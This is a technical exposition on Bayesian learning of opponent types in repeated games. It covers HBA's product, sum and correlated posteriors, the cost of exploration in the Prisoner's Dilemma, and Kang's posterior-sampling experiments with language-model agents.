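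These are averages, and single games vary a lot. After 24 rounds against "mostly A", the odds have reached 99 to 1 in only 46% of games. The learner needs about 60 rounds for a 95% chance of reaching those odds.

A long list of types slows the learner relatively little. With a hundred false types, each as easy to reject as "coin", the total gain has to reach ln 9,900, which takes 48 rounds instead of 24. A false type close to the truth slows the learner much more. Against a type that plays A with probability 0.75 where the true one has 0.8, the gain is 0.007 nats per round and the learner needs more than 650 rounds, though its forecasts in the meantime are off by at most 0.05.

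If the types react to the history, the gains add up along the path, and rounds in which the types agree add nothing. The relevant count is the number of informative rounds, which can be far smaller than the number played.

The KL divergence can also be misleading. In Levy's game, suppose the true type is the one that occasionally plays L. The other type never plays L, so a single L would reveal the true type, and the KL divergence is infinite in every special round. Yet with probability at least 1/2, the true type never plays L. The Hellinger distance is at most 1 in any round, so a rare but decisive event does not dominate the sum.

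### Paying for evidence

In the trigger example, the learner gets evidence about the other agent's type only by playing D. Many pairs of types can likewise be told apart only by a test of this kind, and the learner then has to decide whether the test is worth the possible loss of payoff.

Suppose a learner plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. The partner either always cooperates or is a grudger, who cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. The learner knows that T rounds are left.

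If the learner cooperates until the last round and then defects, it earns 3(T − 1) + 5 points against either type. If it defects in every round, it earns 5T against the unconditional cooperator and 5 against the grudger. Defecting from the start therefore gains 2(T − 1) points against the unconditional cooperator and loses 3(T − 1) against the grudger. It has the higher expected score if the learner assigns a probability above 3/5 to the unconditional cooperator. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to T − 1.

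If tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's last move, replaces the grudger, the length of the game matters a great deal. The learner can defect once, cooperate in the next round, and see how the partner replied. This test loses 6 points against tit-for-tat, however long the game is, and gains 2T − 4 points against the unconditional cooperator, where T is the number of rounds remaining. Even with a belief of only 0.1 in the unconditional cooperator, the test raises the learner's expected score when more than 29 rounds remain.

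A learner that looks only ten rounds ahead will never run it, because in every round the expected gain is 1.6 points and the expected loss is 5.4. In a game of a thousand rounds, the learner forgoes about 194 points in expectation.

According to Albrecht and colleagues, this is the main case in which HBA can benefit from explicit exploration, meaning deliberately choosing an action that does not have the highest expected payoff. The other case is when the learner builds new types during play. HBA's calculation assumes that the true type is already on the list, so it does not include the benefit of discovering a type that is missing from it.

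They point to two earlier treatments. Carmel and Markovitch (1999) represent types as deterministic finite-state machines, programmes with a fixed number of internal states, and study optimal exploration in repeated games. The grudger is then a machine with two states, and nothing the learner does can move it out of the second. Tit-for-tat also has two states, but the learner can always bring it back to the first, so the loss from testing it is limited. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) work in multi-agent reinforcement learning and base exploration on the value of information, meaning how much better the learner expects to do by using what it learns from an observation. In the tit-for-tat example that value is 0.1 × (2T − 4) points, compared with the 5.4.

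When types act randomly, one test is rarely enough to identify the partner's type. If the two possible types forgive a defection with probability 0.8 and 0.5, the learner needs about 24 defections to reach odds of 99 to 1, and each defection lowers its payoff. A learner that maximises its payoff may well stop testing before then and remain uncertain.

A learner that wants certainty in the long run can still get it if the partner's reactions allow repeated tests, by testing in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many tests adds the same squared Hellinger distance, so the sum is infinite and the belief in the true type tends to one. The tests become rarer, with only 20 in the first million rounds, so the average payoff lost per round to testing tends to zero. The method fails against a grudger, because the first test makes later tests impossible.

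### Types that never show

Testing cannot distinguish two types that behave the same way after every history. If a type is just a rule of behaviour, two such types are the same type by definition. But in Harsanyi's model a type also includes costs, tastes and private information, which need not affect what a player does. Levy (2014) notes in the discussion paper version of *Limits to Rational Learning* that if a player's actions do not depend on its type, the others never learn anything about that type.

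Suppose the list has "always A because it likes A", "always A out of habit" and "always B", each with a prior of 1/3. After one A, the learner believes 1/2 in each of the first two and stays there. Someone who reads only the posterior would think the learner had hardly learned anything, when in fact it forecasts every future action with certainty. Whoever draws up the list can avoid the confusion by merging entries whose rules coincide. (When types are redrawn every round, two different sets of weights can be indistinguishable in the same way.)

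In many lists of candidate types, the types differ only in situations that the learner's choices never produce. Whether the resulting uncertainty about the type matters depends on how the learner chooses actions based on its beliefs.

### Acting on a single guess

HBA averages over its beliefs and never has to commit to one type. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models, because they produce their answers by random sampling, are better described as settling on one hypothesis about the other player and reasoning as if it were true. Kang models this as posterior-sampling best response, a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws one strategy from its posterior over a finite list and plays a best response to it.

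Such an agent can lose a lot if its posterior is spread out. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, Kang proves that its expected payoff, by its own beliefs, falls short of the best available by at most

1 − Σ_θ Pr(θ | H)²

This is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior give different types. With beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02. With the trigger example's beliefs of 1/6 and 5/6, it is 0.28 and never changes.

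But in the trigger example the agent loses nothing by not knowing the type after the switch, because both types then play D whatever happens, so the same response is best against both. Kang therefore requires less than full identification. Two types are payoff-equivalent after a given history if every strategy the agent could follow from there on has the same expected payoff against both. The total probability the agent assigns to types equivalent to the true type must tend to 1, however it is divided among them.

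If the agent assigns probability β to types outside this group, the shortfall is at most 2β. With probability 1 − β the agent draws a type from the group and so picks a strategy that is best against the true type. It also believes that the partner's type is in the group with probability 1 − β, so its expected payoff is at least (1 − β)²M, where M is the best payoff against the true type. Under the same beliefs, no strategy has an expected payoff above (1 − β)M + β, which is at most 2β higher.

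Payoff equivalence is still much more demanding than correct prediction. The grudger and the unconditional cooperator look the same as long as the learner cooperates, but they are not equivalent, because a strategy that defects earns 5 points a round against the unconditional cooperator and almost nothing against the grudger. An agent that draws a type afresh every round, starting from a belief of 1/2, soon draws the unconditional cooperator, defects, and finds out which type it faces. If the partner is a grudger, the agent then loses 3 points a round for the rest of the game. HBA with the same belief would have kept cooperating, since 1/2 is below the threshold of 3/5.

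Kang uses these bounds to show that play among such agents eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's list contains the others' true strategies and the condition on beliefs holds. The result excludes games such as matching pennies, for the reasons Norman identified. The proof also assumes that an agent carries out the plan it chose. The bound therefore does not cover an agent that draws a new type every round, because that agent can end up following pieces of different plans.

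In Kang's experiments, agents satisfy the condition on beliefs mostly because of how the lists of strategies are chosen. The lists are short, contain only deterministic strategies, and leave out any that would be indistinguishable from the intended one along the path of play. A false strategy then gets a likelihood of zero the first time it predicts the wrong action, so one round achieves what would otherwise take 24.

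The experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies play each other in five repeated games: Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes; the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above; a game of price promotions between competing firms; a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk; and a game between a seller who can cut quality and a buyer who can refuse to buy. Each game lasts 200 rounds and then continues with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang compares posterior sampling with two simpler procedures: choosing an action directly with the model's reasoning switched off, and predicting the partner's next move before choosing.

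In rounds 190 to 200, all three procedures played actions consistent with some equilibrium 100% of the time in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the seller-buyer game. They differed more on a harder measure, how often the players followed one particular cooperative pattern described in their prompt. Posterior sampling scored between 99.5% and 100%, and both simpler procedures scored 0% in all five games.

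In another experiment, the agents did not know the payoffs and saw only their own, with random noise added. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play followed the cooperative pattern, averaged over 20 runs.

| Game | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs unknown | Direct choice, payoffs unknown | Predict, then choose, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
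| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Price promotions | 100.0% | 75.9% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Seller and buyer | 100.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt told each agent to expect the cooperative strategy from the other, so most of the identification happened before the first round. These numbers therefore don't show that the model can work out a stranger's type. Kang similarly describes the experiment as a test of whether the model can carry out a strategy once it has favourable beliefs. Unlike the other two, the sampling procedure also simulates future play before it chooses, and this planning may explain more of the gap between them than the posterior does.

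The version with unknown payoffs is closer to a learning problem, and the KL rate indicates how hard it is. Each agent has a finite list of possible payoff tables. Every entry in a table is either correct or off by up to two standard deviations of the noise, in steps of half a standard deviation. Each entry therefore has nine possible values, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 tables for a game with four joint actions. Two neighbouring values differ by 0.125 nats per observation, so the agent needs to see the same joint action about 37 times to tell them apart at 99 to 1. The 200 rounds are more than enough for joint actions on the cooperative path.

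For the others, evidence stops once play settles down. An agent that has seen a joint action too rarely still gives some probability to payoff tables that overstate that action's payoff. It will occasionally draw one of these tables and may then leave the path. Kang attributes the lower scores to the agents having to learn the payoffs and coordinate at the same time, but uncertainty about payoffs off the path may also contribute. Kang's condition for payoff learning requires the remaining tables to agree on the value of every strategy the agent could follow, including those that leave the path, and settled cooperation does not produce the evidence for that.

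## Types redrawn every round: the sum posterior

If the game redraws the types every round, the learner needs to find Υ, and the guarantees for the product posterior no longer apply. The product is the probability that a single type produced the whole record, but after a few rounds the record usually comes from more than one type.

### How multiplying fails

Albrecht and colleagues show the failure with two types, "always A" and "always B". Suppose a fair coin toss picks the partner's type in every round, and the partner's first action is A. The product for "always B" falls to zero, so the learner is certain that the next action will also be A, although the true probability of A is one half. When the partner first plays B, the product for "always A" falls to zero too. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the learner's beliefs are undefined. This happens in the third round on average,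 and the chance of getting through ten rounds without it is 1 in 512.

Types that give every action a positive probability avoid the division by zero, but not the underlying problem. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, studies a method from computer poker that draws a handful of candidate strategies and computes a product posterior over them. His example is rock-paper-scissors with three candidates:

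| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The opponent chooses each action with probability 1/3, the average of the three candidate strategies. After t rounds, each action has occurred about t/3 times, so the candidates' likelihoods are about 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030, each raised to the power t/3. The first is the largest, so its share of the total tends to one. Ganzfried's opponent has one fixed strategy that is not among the candidates. The calculation also covers an opponent whose type the game redraws evenly from the three candidates each round, because that opponent's actions have the same distribution.

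The odds of the first candidate over the third grow by only about 2% a round, so they take about 214 rounds to reach 99 to 1. The learner eventually becomes sure that its opponent plays rock one time in five. It responds with scissors and expects to gain 0.2 points a round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, but it actually averages zero.

In general, the product posterior settles on the type whose action probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the average behaviour. If two types tie, it does not settle. Suppose the partner is equally likely in each round to be "mostly A", which plays A with probability 0.8, or its mirror image "mostly B". Each A multiplies the odds on "mostly A" by 4, and each B divides them by 4. After 100 rounds, it is common to have seen ten more As than Bs, or the reverse, which produces odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, on one type. A later run of the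 other action reverses them. In nearly every round, the learner forecasts A with probability close to 0.8 or 0.2, although the true probability is always 0.5.

### Adding instead of multiplying

In the work that introduced HBA, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replaced the product with a sum that gave more weight to recent rounds, so that a type could recover after the other agent took an action that the type had ruled out. HBA used this rule against visitors to the London exhibition, with weights that fell to zero after six rounds. It won 53.71% of the time at Rock-Paper-Scissors, compared with 43.98% for the rival algorithm. The rival learned the frequencies of the visitors' actions and did not use types, so the difference does not show how much the sum contributed.

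Giving every round the same weight produces the sum posterior:

L(H | θ) = π_j(H⁰, a⁰, θ) + π_j(H¹, a¹, θ) + … + π_j(Hᵗ⁻¹, aᵗ⁻¹, θ)

If the two types are "always A" and "always B", the first type's total is the number of As so far and the second's is the number of Bs. If the learner starts with equal beliefs, its belief in "always A" is the share of As, which tends to one half when a fair coin picks the type each round.

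The sum posterior is a weighted average of one-round posteriors. Each one comes from applying Bayes' rule to that round's action alone, starting from the original prior, and is weighted by the probability that the prior gave to the action. The rule therefore treats every round as a new draw, which is right when types are redrawn. The sum itself is not the probability of the record under any hypothesis, and it can be far larger than one.

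It also means each observation changes the beliefs less as the record grows. In the running example, one more action after 1,000 rounds moves the belief by less than a thousandth. The learner has to keep the running totals because it can't compute its next beliefs from the current ones alone.

### Overlap, stochasticity and Theorem 2

When do these beliefs converge to Υ? Albrecht and colleagues answer with two quantities that the learner can compute from the history and its list of types. Let m be the number of types on the list for agent j, and k the number of actions. The average overlap is

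AO = (1/t) Σ_τ [at least two types could have played a^τ] × (1/m) Σ_θ π_j(H^τ, a^τ, θ)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A round therefore adds nothing if only one type gave the observed action a positive probability. Any other round adds the average probability that the types gave to that action.

The average stochasticity is

AS = (1/t) Σ_τ (1/m) Σ_θ (1 − max_a π_j(H^τ, a, θ)) / (1 − 1/k)

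Stochasticity is 0 if every type always has one action that it plays with certainty, and 1 if every type chooses uniformly at random. "Always A" and "always B" have zero overlap and zero stochasticity. If the types are instead "always A" and "coin", and the partner plays A in every round, overlap is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75, and stochasticity is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5.

Theorem 2 covers fixed types and independent redrawn types. If AO and AS tend to zero for every other agent as the game goes on, the sum posterior's belief in each profile of true types tends to that profile's probability under Υ.

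The proof compares how fast the totals grow. After history H, agent j plays action a with probability

F(a | H) = Σ_θ Υ(θ) · π_j(H, a, θ)

where Υ(θ) is the probability that the game assigns type θ to agent j. The total for type θ therefore grows in that round, on average, by

Σ_a F(a | H) · π_j(H, a, θ)

With zero overlap, no other type can play an action that θ can play. For those actions F(a | H) equals Υ(θ) · π_j(H, a, θ), so θ's growth rate is Υ(θ) times the sum of the squared probabilities π_j(H, a, θ)². With zero stochasticity, one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, so the squares add up to 1 and the growth rate is Υ(θ). The growth rates of all the types add up to 1, so type θ's share of the total tends to Υ(θ). Multiplying the results for the separate agents gives the belief in a profile.

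To get from the totals to their growth rates, Albrecht and colleagues use L'Hôpital's rule, a result about derivatives, but the totals change in jumps. The strong law of large numbers for bounded martingale differences repairs this step. It implies that the difference between a total and the sum of its expected increases becomes negligible relative to t, even when the types react to the history. Ganzfried uses the same law for a learner whose own choices depend on what it has seen.

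The theorem's conditions are strong enough to make the rule almost trivial. If the types never share an action and never randomise, every action reveals the type that produced it. Each round adds 1 to that type's total and 0 to the others, so the learner is counting how often each type has come up. Its belief in a type therefore has the usual standard error of a sample proportion. If Υ gives a type probability 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.01 after 2,100 rounds.

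The conditions need to hold only in the long-run average, so the types may overlap and randomise to any degree at the beginning. But any positive probability counts as overlap, however small, so if every type on the list gives every action at least a one-in-a-million chance, the types overlap in every round.

### What happens when types overlap

Albrecht and colleagues show that the rule fails with the types "always A" and "coin" when the partner is always "always A". After t rounds, the total is t for "always A" and t/2 for "coin". The beliefs are therefore 2/3 and 1/3 after every round, although the correct beliefs are 1 and 0. The learner forecasts A with probability 5/6 however many As it sees, whereas the product posterior would give 0.9995 after ten rounds.

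Albrecht and colleagues note that the example also works when types are redrawn every round. Suppose Υ gives "always A" probability u and "coin" probability 1 − u. The partner then plays A with probability (1 + u)/2, and the belief in "always A" tends to (1 + u)/(2 + u).

| Probability of "always A" under Υ | Belief in "always A" | True probability of A | Forecast of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
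| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.778 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 0.636 | 0.875 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

Whatever Υ is, the belief ends up between 1/2 and 2/3, and more data do not widen this range. The belief is correct only if u is about 0.618.

Overlap can put a false type ahead of the true one. Suppose the list contains "always A" and "mostly A", which plays A with probability 0.8, and the partner is "mostly A" in every round. "Always A" gains 0.8 per round on average, because it assigns probability 1 to A and 0 to B. "Mostly A" gains 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The belief in "always A" therefore tends to 0.54, even though the partner sometimes plays B, which "always A" never would.

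The theory of forecasting explains this through scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to what then happens. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Multiplying probabilities amounts to scoring each type by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed action. This score is proper, so against a fixed partner no false type can do better on average than the true one. Adding probabilities amounts to scoring each type by the probability itself. This score is not proper, because a type does best on average by putting all its probability on the partner's most likely action, even if the partner randomises.

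### The general limit

For types that ignore the history, a single formula gives the limit of the sum posterior for any list, any Υ and any prior. It does not appear in Albrecht and colleagues' article, but it follows from their definitions. Write π(a, θ) for the probability that type θ plays a, and for each pair of types let

G(θ, θ′) = Σ_a π(a, θ) · π(a, θ′)

This inner product is the probability that the two types would choose the same action if each chose independently. For θ = θ′ it is the probability that a type would choose the same action in two independent draws.

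In the long run, action a occurs in a share F(a) = Σ_θ′ Υ(θ′) π(a, θ′) of the rounds. The total for θ, divided by t, therefore tends to Σ_a F(a) π(a, θ), which equals Σ_θ′ G(θ, θ′) Υ(θ′). Treating G as a matrix and Υ as a vector, we can write this as (GΥ)(θ), and the belief satisfies

Pr_j(θ | H) → P_j(θ) · (GΥ)(θ) / Σ_θ′ P_j(θ′) · (GΥ)(θ′)

For "always A" and "coin", G has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). If Υ = (1, 0), then GΥ = (1, 0.5), and equal priors give posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, as before. If the types react to the history, G changes from round to round, so we use its average over the rounds instead.

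If the game redraws Ganzfried's three candidates evenly, each action occurs a third of the time, so every candidate gains 1/3 per round and the sum posterior ends at the correct 1/3 each. The product posterior is badly wrong in this case. But if the opponent always has the first type, GΥ is (0.36, 0.28, 0.36), so the learner believes equally in the first and third candidates and only slightly less in the second. The correct answer in the even case therefore comes more from the equal priors than from what the learner has observed.

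With equal priors, the limit equals Υ for every possible Υ exactly when G is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose the limit always equals Υ. If Υ puts all its weight on θ, the belief in any other type θ′ must be zero, so G(θ, θ′) = 0 and the two types have no action in common. If Υ splits its weight evenly between θ and θ′, the beliefs in them must be equal, so G(θ, θ) = G(θ′, θ′), which means the two types are equally likely to repeat an action.

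### Stochasticity is not the real obstacle

Theorem 2 requires zero stochasticity, which makes every diagonal entry of G equal to 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because any common diagonal value works in the formula. Suppose there are four actions, and one type chooses evenly between A and B while the other chooses evenly between C and D. Stochasticity is then 2/3, but G is one half times the identity, so with equal priors the sum posterior still converges to Υ.

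Differences in how randomly the types act do cause errors, even when the types share no actions. Suppose one type always plays A and the other chooses evenly between B and C. Each action still reveals the type, so a learner that counted types would find Υ. The sum posterior, however, adds 1 to the first type's total each time that type comes up, but only 0.5 to the second type's total when the second comes up. If Υ is (0.5, 0.5), the beliefs converge to 2/3 and 1/3.

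A little overlap, however, distorts the beliefs only slightly. Suppose three types each favour a different action out of ten, and each always chooses uniformly at random in 10% of rounds. Each type then plays its favourite with probability 0.91 and every other action with probability 0.01. The diagonal entries of G are 0.829 and the others 0.019. A type with probability 0.70 under Υ ends with a belief of 0.68. Average overlap in this game is about 0.29 because every type can play every action, so average overlap can be well above zero even when the beliefs are nearly correct. G is a better guide for judging a list of types, and computing it requires only the types.

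### The prior never washes out

The prior permanently affects the sum posterior, whereas the product posterior multiplies evidence together until the prior hardly matters. This too follows from the definitions, though Albrecht and colleagues do not mention it.

The earlier types "always A" and "always B", redrawn evenly so that Υ = (0.5, 0.5), satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2. If the learner starts with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, its beliefs tend to those same values, because both totals grow like t/2 and cancel. After a million rounds with as many As as Bs, the learner still forecasts A with probability 0.9.

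A learner whose prior matches the true distribution still converges to the wrong beliefs, because the same information enters twice, through the prior and through the counts. If Υ and the prior are both (0.9, 0.1), the belief in the first type tends to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, and the belief in the second tends to 0.012.

Theorem 2 puts no condition on the prior. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, notes that priors may be arbitrary unless a theorem restricts them, and Theorem 1 requires them to be positive. The error is in the last step of the proof of Theorem 2, which adds up the growth rates and finds that the denominator of Bayes' rule is 1. Both the numerator and the denominator should include the prior. The same step appears in the first published version (by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy), the thesis and the later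 article. All three illustrate the theorem with uniform priors, which cancel.

The theorem therefore holds for redrawn types if the prior gives equal probability to every type that Υ can assign. For fixed types, the prior only has to give the true type positive probability, because under the theorem's conditions the totals of all other types become negligible.

This matters for anyone who also follows Albrecht and colleagues' advice to compute priors automatically. One of their methods makes a type's prior probability proportional to the tenth power of the payoff the learner could earn against it in five rounds, so a type that offers 25% more payoff starts with about nine times the probability. In their experiments, the partner kept one type and the learner used the product posterior, which often found the true type within three to five rounds, so the prior's effect on the beliefs soon disappeared.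 With the sum posterior and redrawn types, the factor of nine would remain forever. Only a uniform prior is safe there, unless the learner uses a different rule that corrects for G and the prior, or holds a posterior over Υ itself.

### Can a designer avoid overlap?

Albrecht and colleagues defend the two conditions on practical grounds. Agents that learn by trial and error usually randomise a lot at first, to find out what works, and less later, so their stochasticity fades by itself.

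To illustrate this, they simulated a random game with two players, ten actions and 100 states. The partner had three types, all of them reinforcement learners, which learn from the rewards their actions bring. Each type was ε-greedy, choosing a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one that looked best. Between rounds 1,000 and 2,000, ε fell steadily from 0.7 to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, they tracked the overlap, the stochasticity and the error, which was the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's beliefs and Υ. The sum posterior converged to Υ as the overlap and the stochasticity declined.

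At ε = 0.7 a type plays its favourite action with probability 0.37 and each of the other nine with probability 0.07, so the early rounds provide little evidence about the type. The sum posterior gives all rounds equal weight, so the error from the early rounds shrinks only as later rounds outnumber them. By round 10,000 the first 2,000 rounds still make up a fifth of the total.

The simulation is a single run, and Albrecht and colleagues set the types' payoffs so that overlap would eventually vanish. It confirms that the theorem applies to partners that learn, provided their types end up preferring different actions, but it isn't evidence that they usually do.

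They argue that the designer should avoid overlap when drawing up the list of types, because types that overlap heavily are nearly the same. Such types lead to nearly the same predictions when the learner plans ahead, so including them only uses more time and memory.

This holds for types that act alike everywhere, but overlap measures agreement only on the actions that occurred. The grudger and the unconditional cooperator have an average overlap of 1 as long as the learner cooperates, yet they are far from redundant for a learner considering defection.

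The designer also has no control over how the partners behave, only over which types are on the list. In the food-collecting game, the type that heads for the closest food and the type that heads for the food nearest the group's centre will often walk towards the same item. If real partners behave in both ways, deleting one of these types to reduce overlap breaks the assumption that every true type is on the list.

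The number of actions also limits whether overlap can vanish. If Υ can assign every type on the list, overlap can vanish only if the types mostly choose different actions in the same situation, so there must be at least as many actions as types. The simulation had three types and ten actions. At the exhibition, HBA had five types for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two actions, and six for Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has three.

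## Correlated types: the correlated posterior

Theorem 2 assumes that the game draws each agent's type independently. To show what happens when types are correlated, Albrecht and colleagues use the game in which a fair coin decides every round which of two partners is "always A" and which is "always B". In the profile (A, B), partner 1 is "always A" and partner 2 is "always B". Υ gives probability 0.5 to (A, B) and 0.5 to (B, A).

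The types don't overlap or randomise, so the sum posterior works for each partner separately. The learner's belief that partner 1 is "always A" tends to 0.5, as does its belief about partner 2, and both are correct. But the learner multiplies these beliefs to get its belief in a profile, so it puts 0.25 on each of the four profiles, and half of its belief is on profiles that never occur.

### Why separate beliefs cannot work

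Suppose the learner believes that partner 1 is "always A" with probability p and that partner 2 is "always A" with probability q. Its belief in (A, A) is p × q, which should be zero, so p or q must be zero. If p is zero, its belief in (A, B) is also zero, when it should be 0.5. If q is zero, the same happens to (B, A). No values of p and q give the right answer, so every rule that multiplies one belief per agent fails here, even with more data, a better way of updating each belief, or the exact odds for each partner.

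A learner that keeps a separate belief about each partner minimizes KL divergence by getting each partner's probabilities right and multiplying them. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) uses this fact to track cars on a motorway with a separate belief for each car. The remaining divergence equals the mutual information between the agents' types, which measures how much one agent's type reveals about another's. In the example, where the partners always have different types, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per round, because the learner gives each pair of actions that occurs a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the partners had different types in only 60% of rounds, it would be 0.02 nats.

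### Scoring whole profiles

The correlated posterior, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced in 2014, keeps one belief for each profile θ:

Pr(θ | H) = η · P(θ) · Σ_τ Π_j π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ_j)

Here P(θ) is the prior for the whole profile, θ_j is agent j's type in it, and η scales the beliefs so that they add up to one. For each profile, the learner multiplies the probabilities that the profile's types gave to the agents' actions in each round, then adds these products over rounds. With the sum posterior, the learner instead adds each agent's probabilities over rounds, then multiplies these sums across agents, which loses the information about which actions occurred together.

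Suppose the coin produces (A, B) three times and (B, A) three times in six rounds, and the learner initially gives all four profiles equal probability.

| Round | Actions | Correlated: (A, B) | Correlated: (B, A) | Sum: (A, B) | Sum: (B, A) | Sum: (A, A) and (B, B) together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | A, B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
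| 3 | B, A | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 4 | A, B | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| 5 | B, A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.480 |
| 6 | B, A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The two rules agree for two rounds, because a product distribution can represent a belief in a single profile. They diverge once the second profile appears. From then on, the correlated posterior on each pair of actions equals the share of rounds in which that pair occurred, so pairs that never occurred get probability zero.

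### Theorem 3 and what "complete" covers

Theorem 3 applies to correlated type distributions. If average overlap and average stochasticity tend to zero for every other agent, the correlated posterior probability of each profile of true types tends to that profile's probability under Υ.

Albrecht and colleagues prove it in one line, by analogy with Theorem 2. The analogy works because the learner can treat all the other agents as one agent, whose types are the profiles and whose actions are the joint actions. Given their types and the history, the agents randomise independently, so the probability that a profile produces a joint action is the product in the formula. The correlated posterior is therefore the sum posterior for the merged agent. The conditions also carry over. Two different profiles differ in at least one agent's type, and if that agent's types never share an action, the profiles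 never share a joint action. If no type randomises, no profile does. A profile's total then grows by Υ(θ) per round on average, as before.

Albrecht and colleagues call the correlated posterior complete because it covers pure and mixed, independent and correlated type distributions. An independent distribution is a special case of a correlated one, and a fixed profile is a special case of both. However, the posterior requires a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the conditions on overlap, stochasticity and the prior still apply in every case.

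Overlap between types harms the correlated posterior as much as it harms the sum posterior. Suppose both partners always have the type "always A", and the list for each also contains "coin". After t rounds the totals for the four profiles are t, t/2, t/2 and t/4, so the belief in the true profile stays at 4/9 forever, the same as the sum posterior's 2/3 × 2/3. With the product posterior, that belief reaches 0.998 after ten rounds. For fixed types that overlap, the "complete" rule is therefore worse than the standard product posterior.

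The correlated posterior can also miss most of a correlation. Suppose the coin now assigns the types "mostly A" and "mostly B", which play their favourite actions with probability 0.8. For the merged agent, each entry of the matrix G from the sum posterior's general limit is the product of the separate agents' entries. The belief tends to 0.28 for each of the two possible profiles and 0.22 for each of the two impossible ones. The partners choose different actions in 68% of rounds, but the learner forecasts 52%, barely above the 50% forecast by a learner that assumes independence.

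The condition on stochasticity loosens in the same way as for the sum posterior. If types don't overlap, it is enough that each agent's types are all equally likely to repeat an action, though this likelihood can differ between agents.

As with the sum posterior, the prior's influence never fades, so Theorem 3 needs the same correction as Theorem 2. When types are redrawn, the prior must be equal across all profiles that Υ can assign. Designers can safely give zero prior probability to profiles they know are impossible, but they should not use P to express a guess about how often the possible ones occur.

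A full table also requires more data than the sum posterior. With ten agents and two types each, at most 100 of the 1,024 possible type profiles can appear in 100 rounds. If the types are independent and evenly drawn, there is at least a 90% chance that the next round produces a profile to which the learner assigns probability zero. After the same 100 rounds, the sum posterior would estimate each agent's type probabilities to within about 0.05.

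### Fixed types: correlation in the prior

If every agent keeps its type, the truth is a single type profile. Assigning probability 1 to that profile is the same as assigning probability 1 to each agent's type in it, so separate beliefs about each agent can always represent certainty in the truth. This holds even if the types were correlated when they were drawn, as when a company sends out two robots that always run the same programme. Theorem 1 still applies, and separate product posteriors lose nothing in the limit.

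Separate beliefs about each agent also give the exact posterior at every step if the prior is independent across agents and every action is public. The probability of the record given a type profile is then a product with one factor per agent, so Bayes' rule updates the belief about each agent using only that agent's factor. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) makes this point for multi-stage games and adds that when types are correlated, one player's actions can also signal another's type.

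A joint prior allows the learner to use those signals. Suppose the learner knows that one partner is "mostly A" and the other "mostly B" for the whole game, but not which is which. Partner 1 plays A and partner 2 plays B. These actions have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under (A, B) and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under (B, A), so the learner's belief in (A, B) rises from 0.5 to 0.94. With separate beliefs about each partner, it would rise only to 0.64, and the two profiles the learner knows to be impossible would get 0.32. Because each partner's actions are evidence about both, the learner needs about three rounds instead of six to reach odds of 99 to 1.

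Knowing how agents' types are correlated can reduce the bound on a learner's total prediction loss, and the reduction grows with the number of agents. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth. For ten agents with independent types, each equally likely to be one of two, w is 1/1,024 and the logarithm is 6.9. If the learner knows that all ten have the same type, w is 1/2 and the logarithm is 0.7. But if the learner assumes a constraint that is wrong, the truth has a prior of zero, and Bayesian updating can never raise it.

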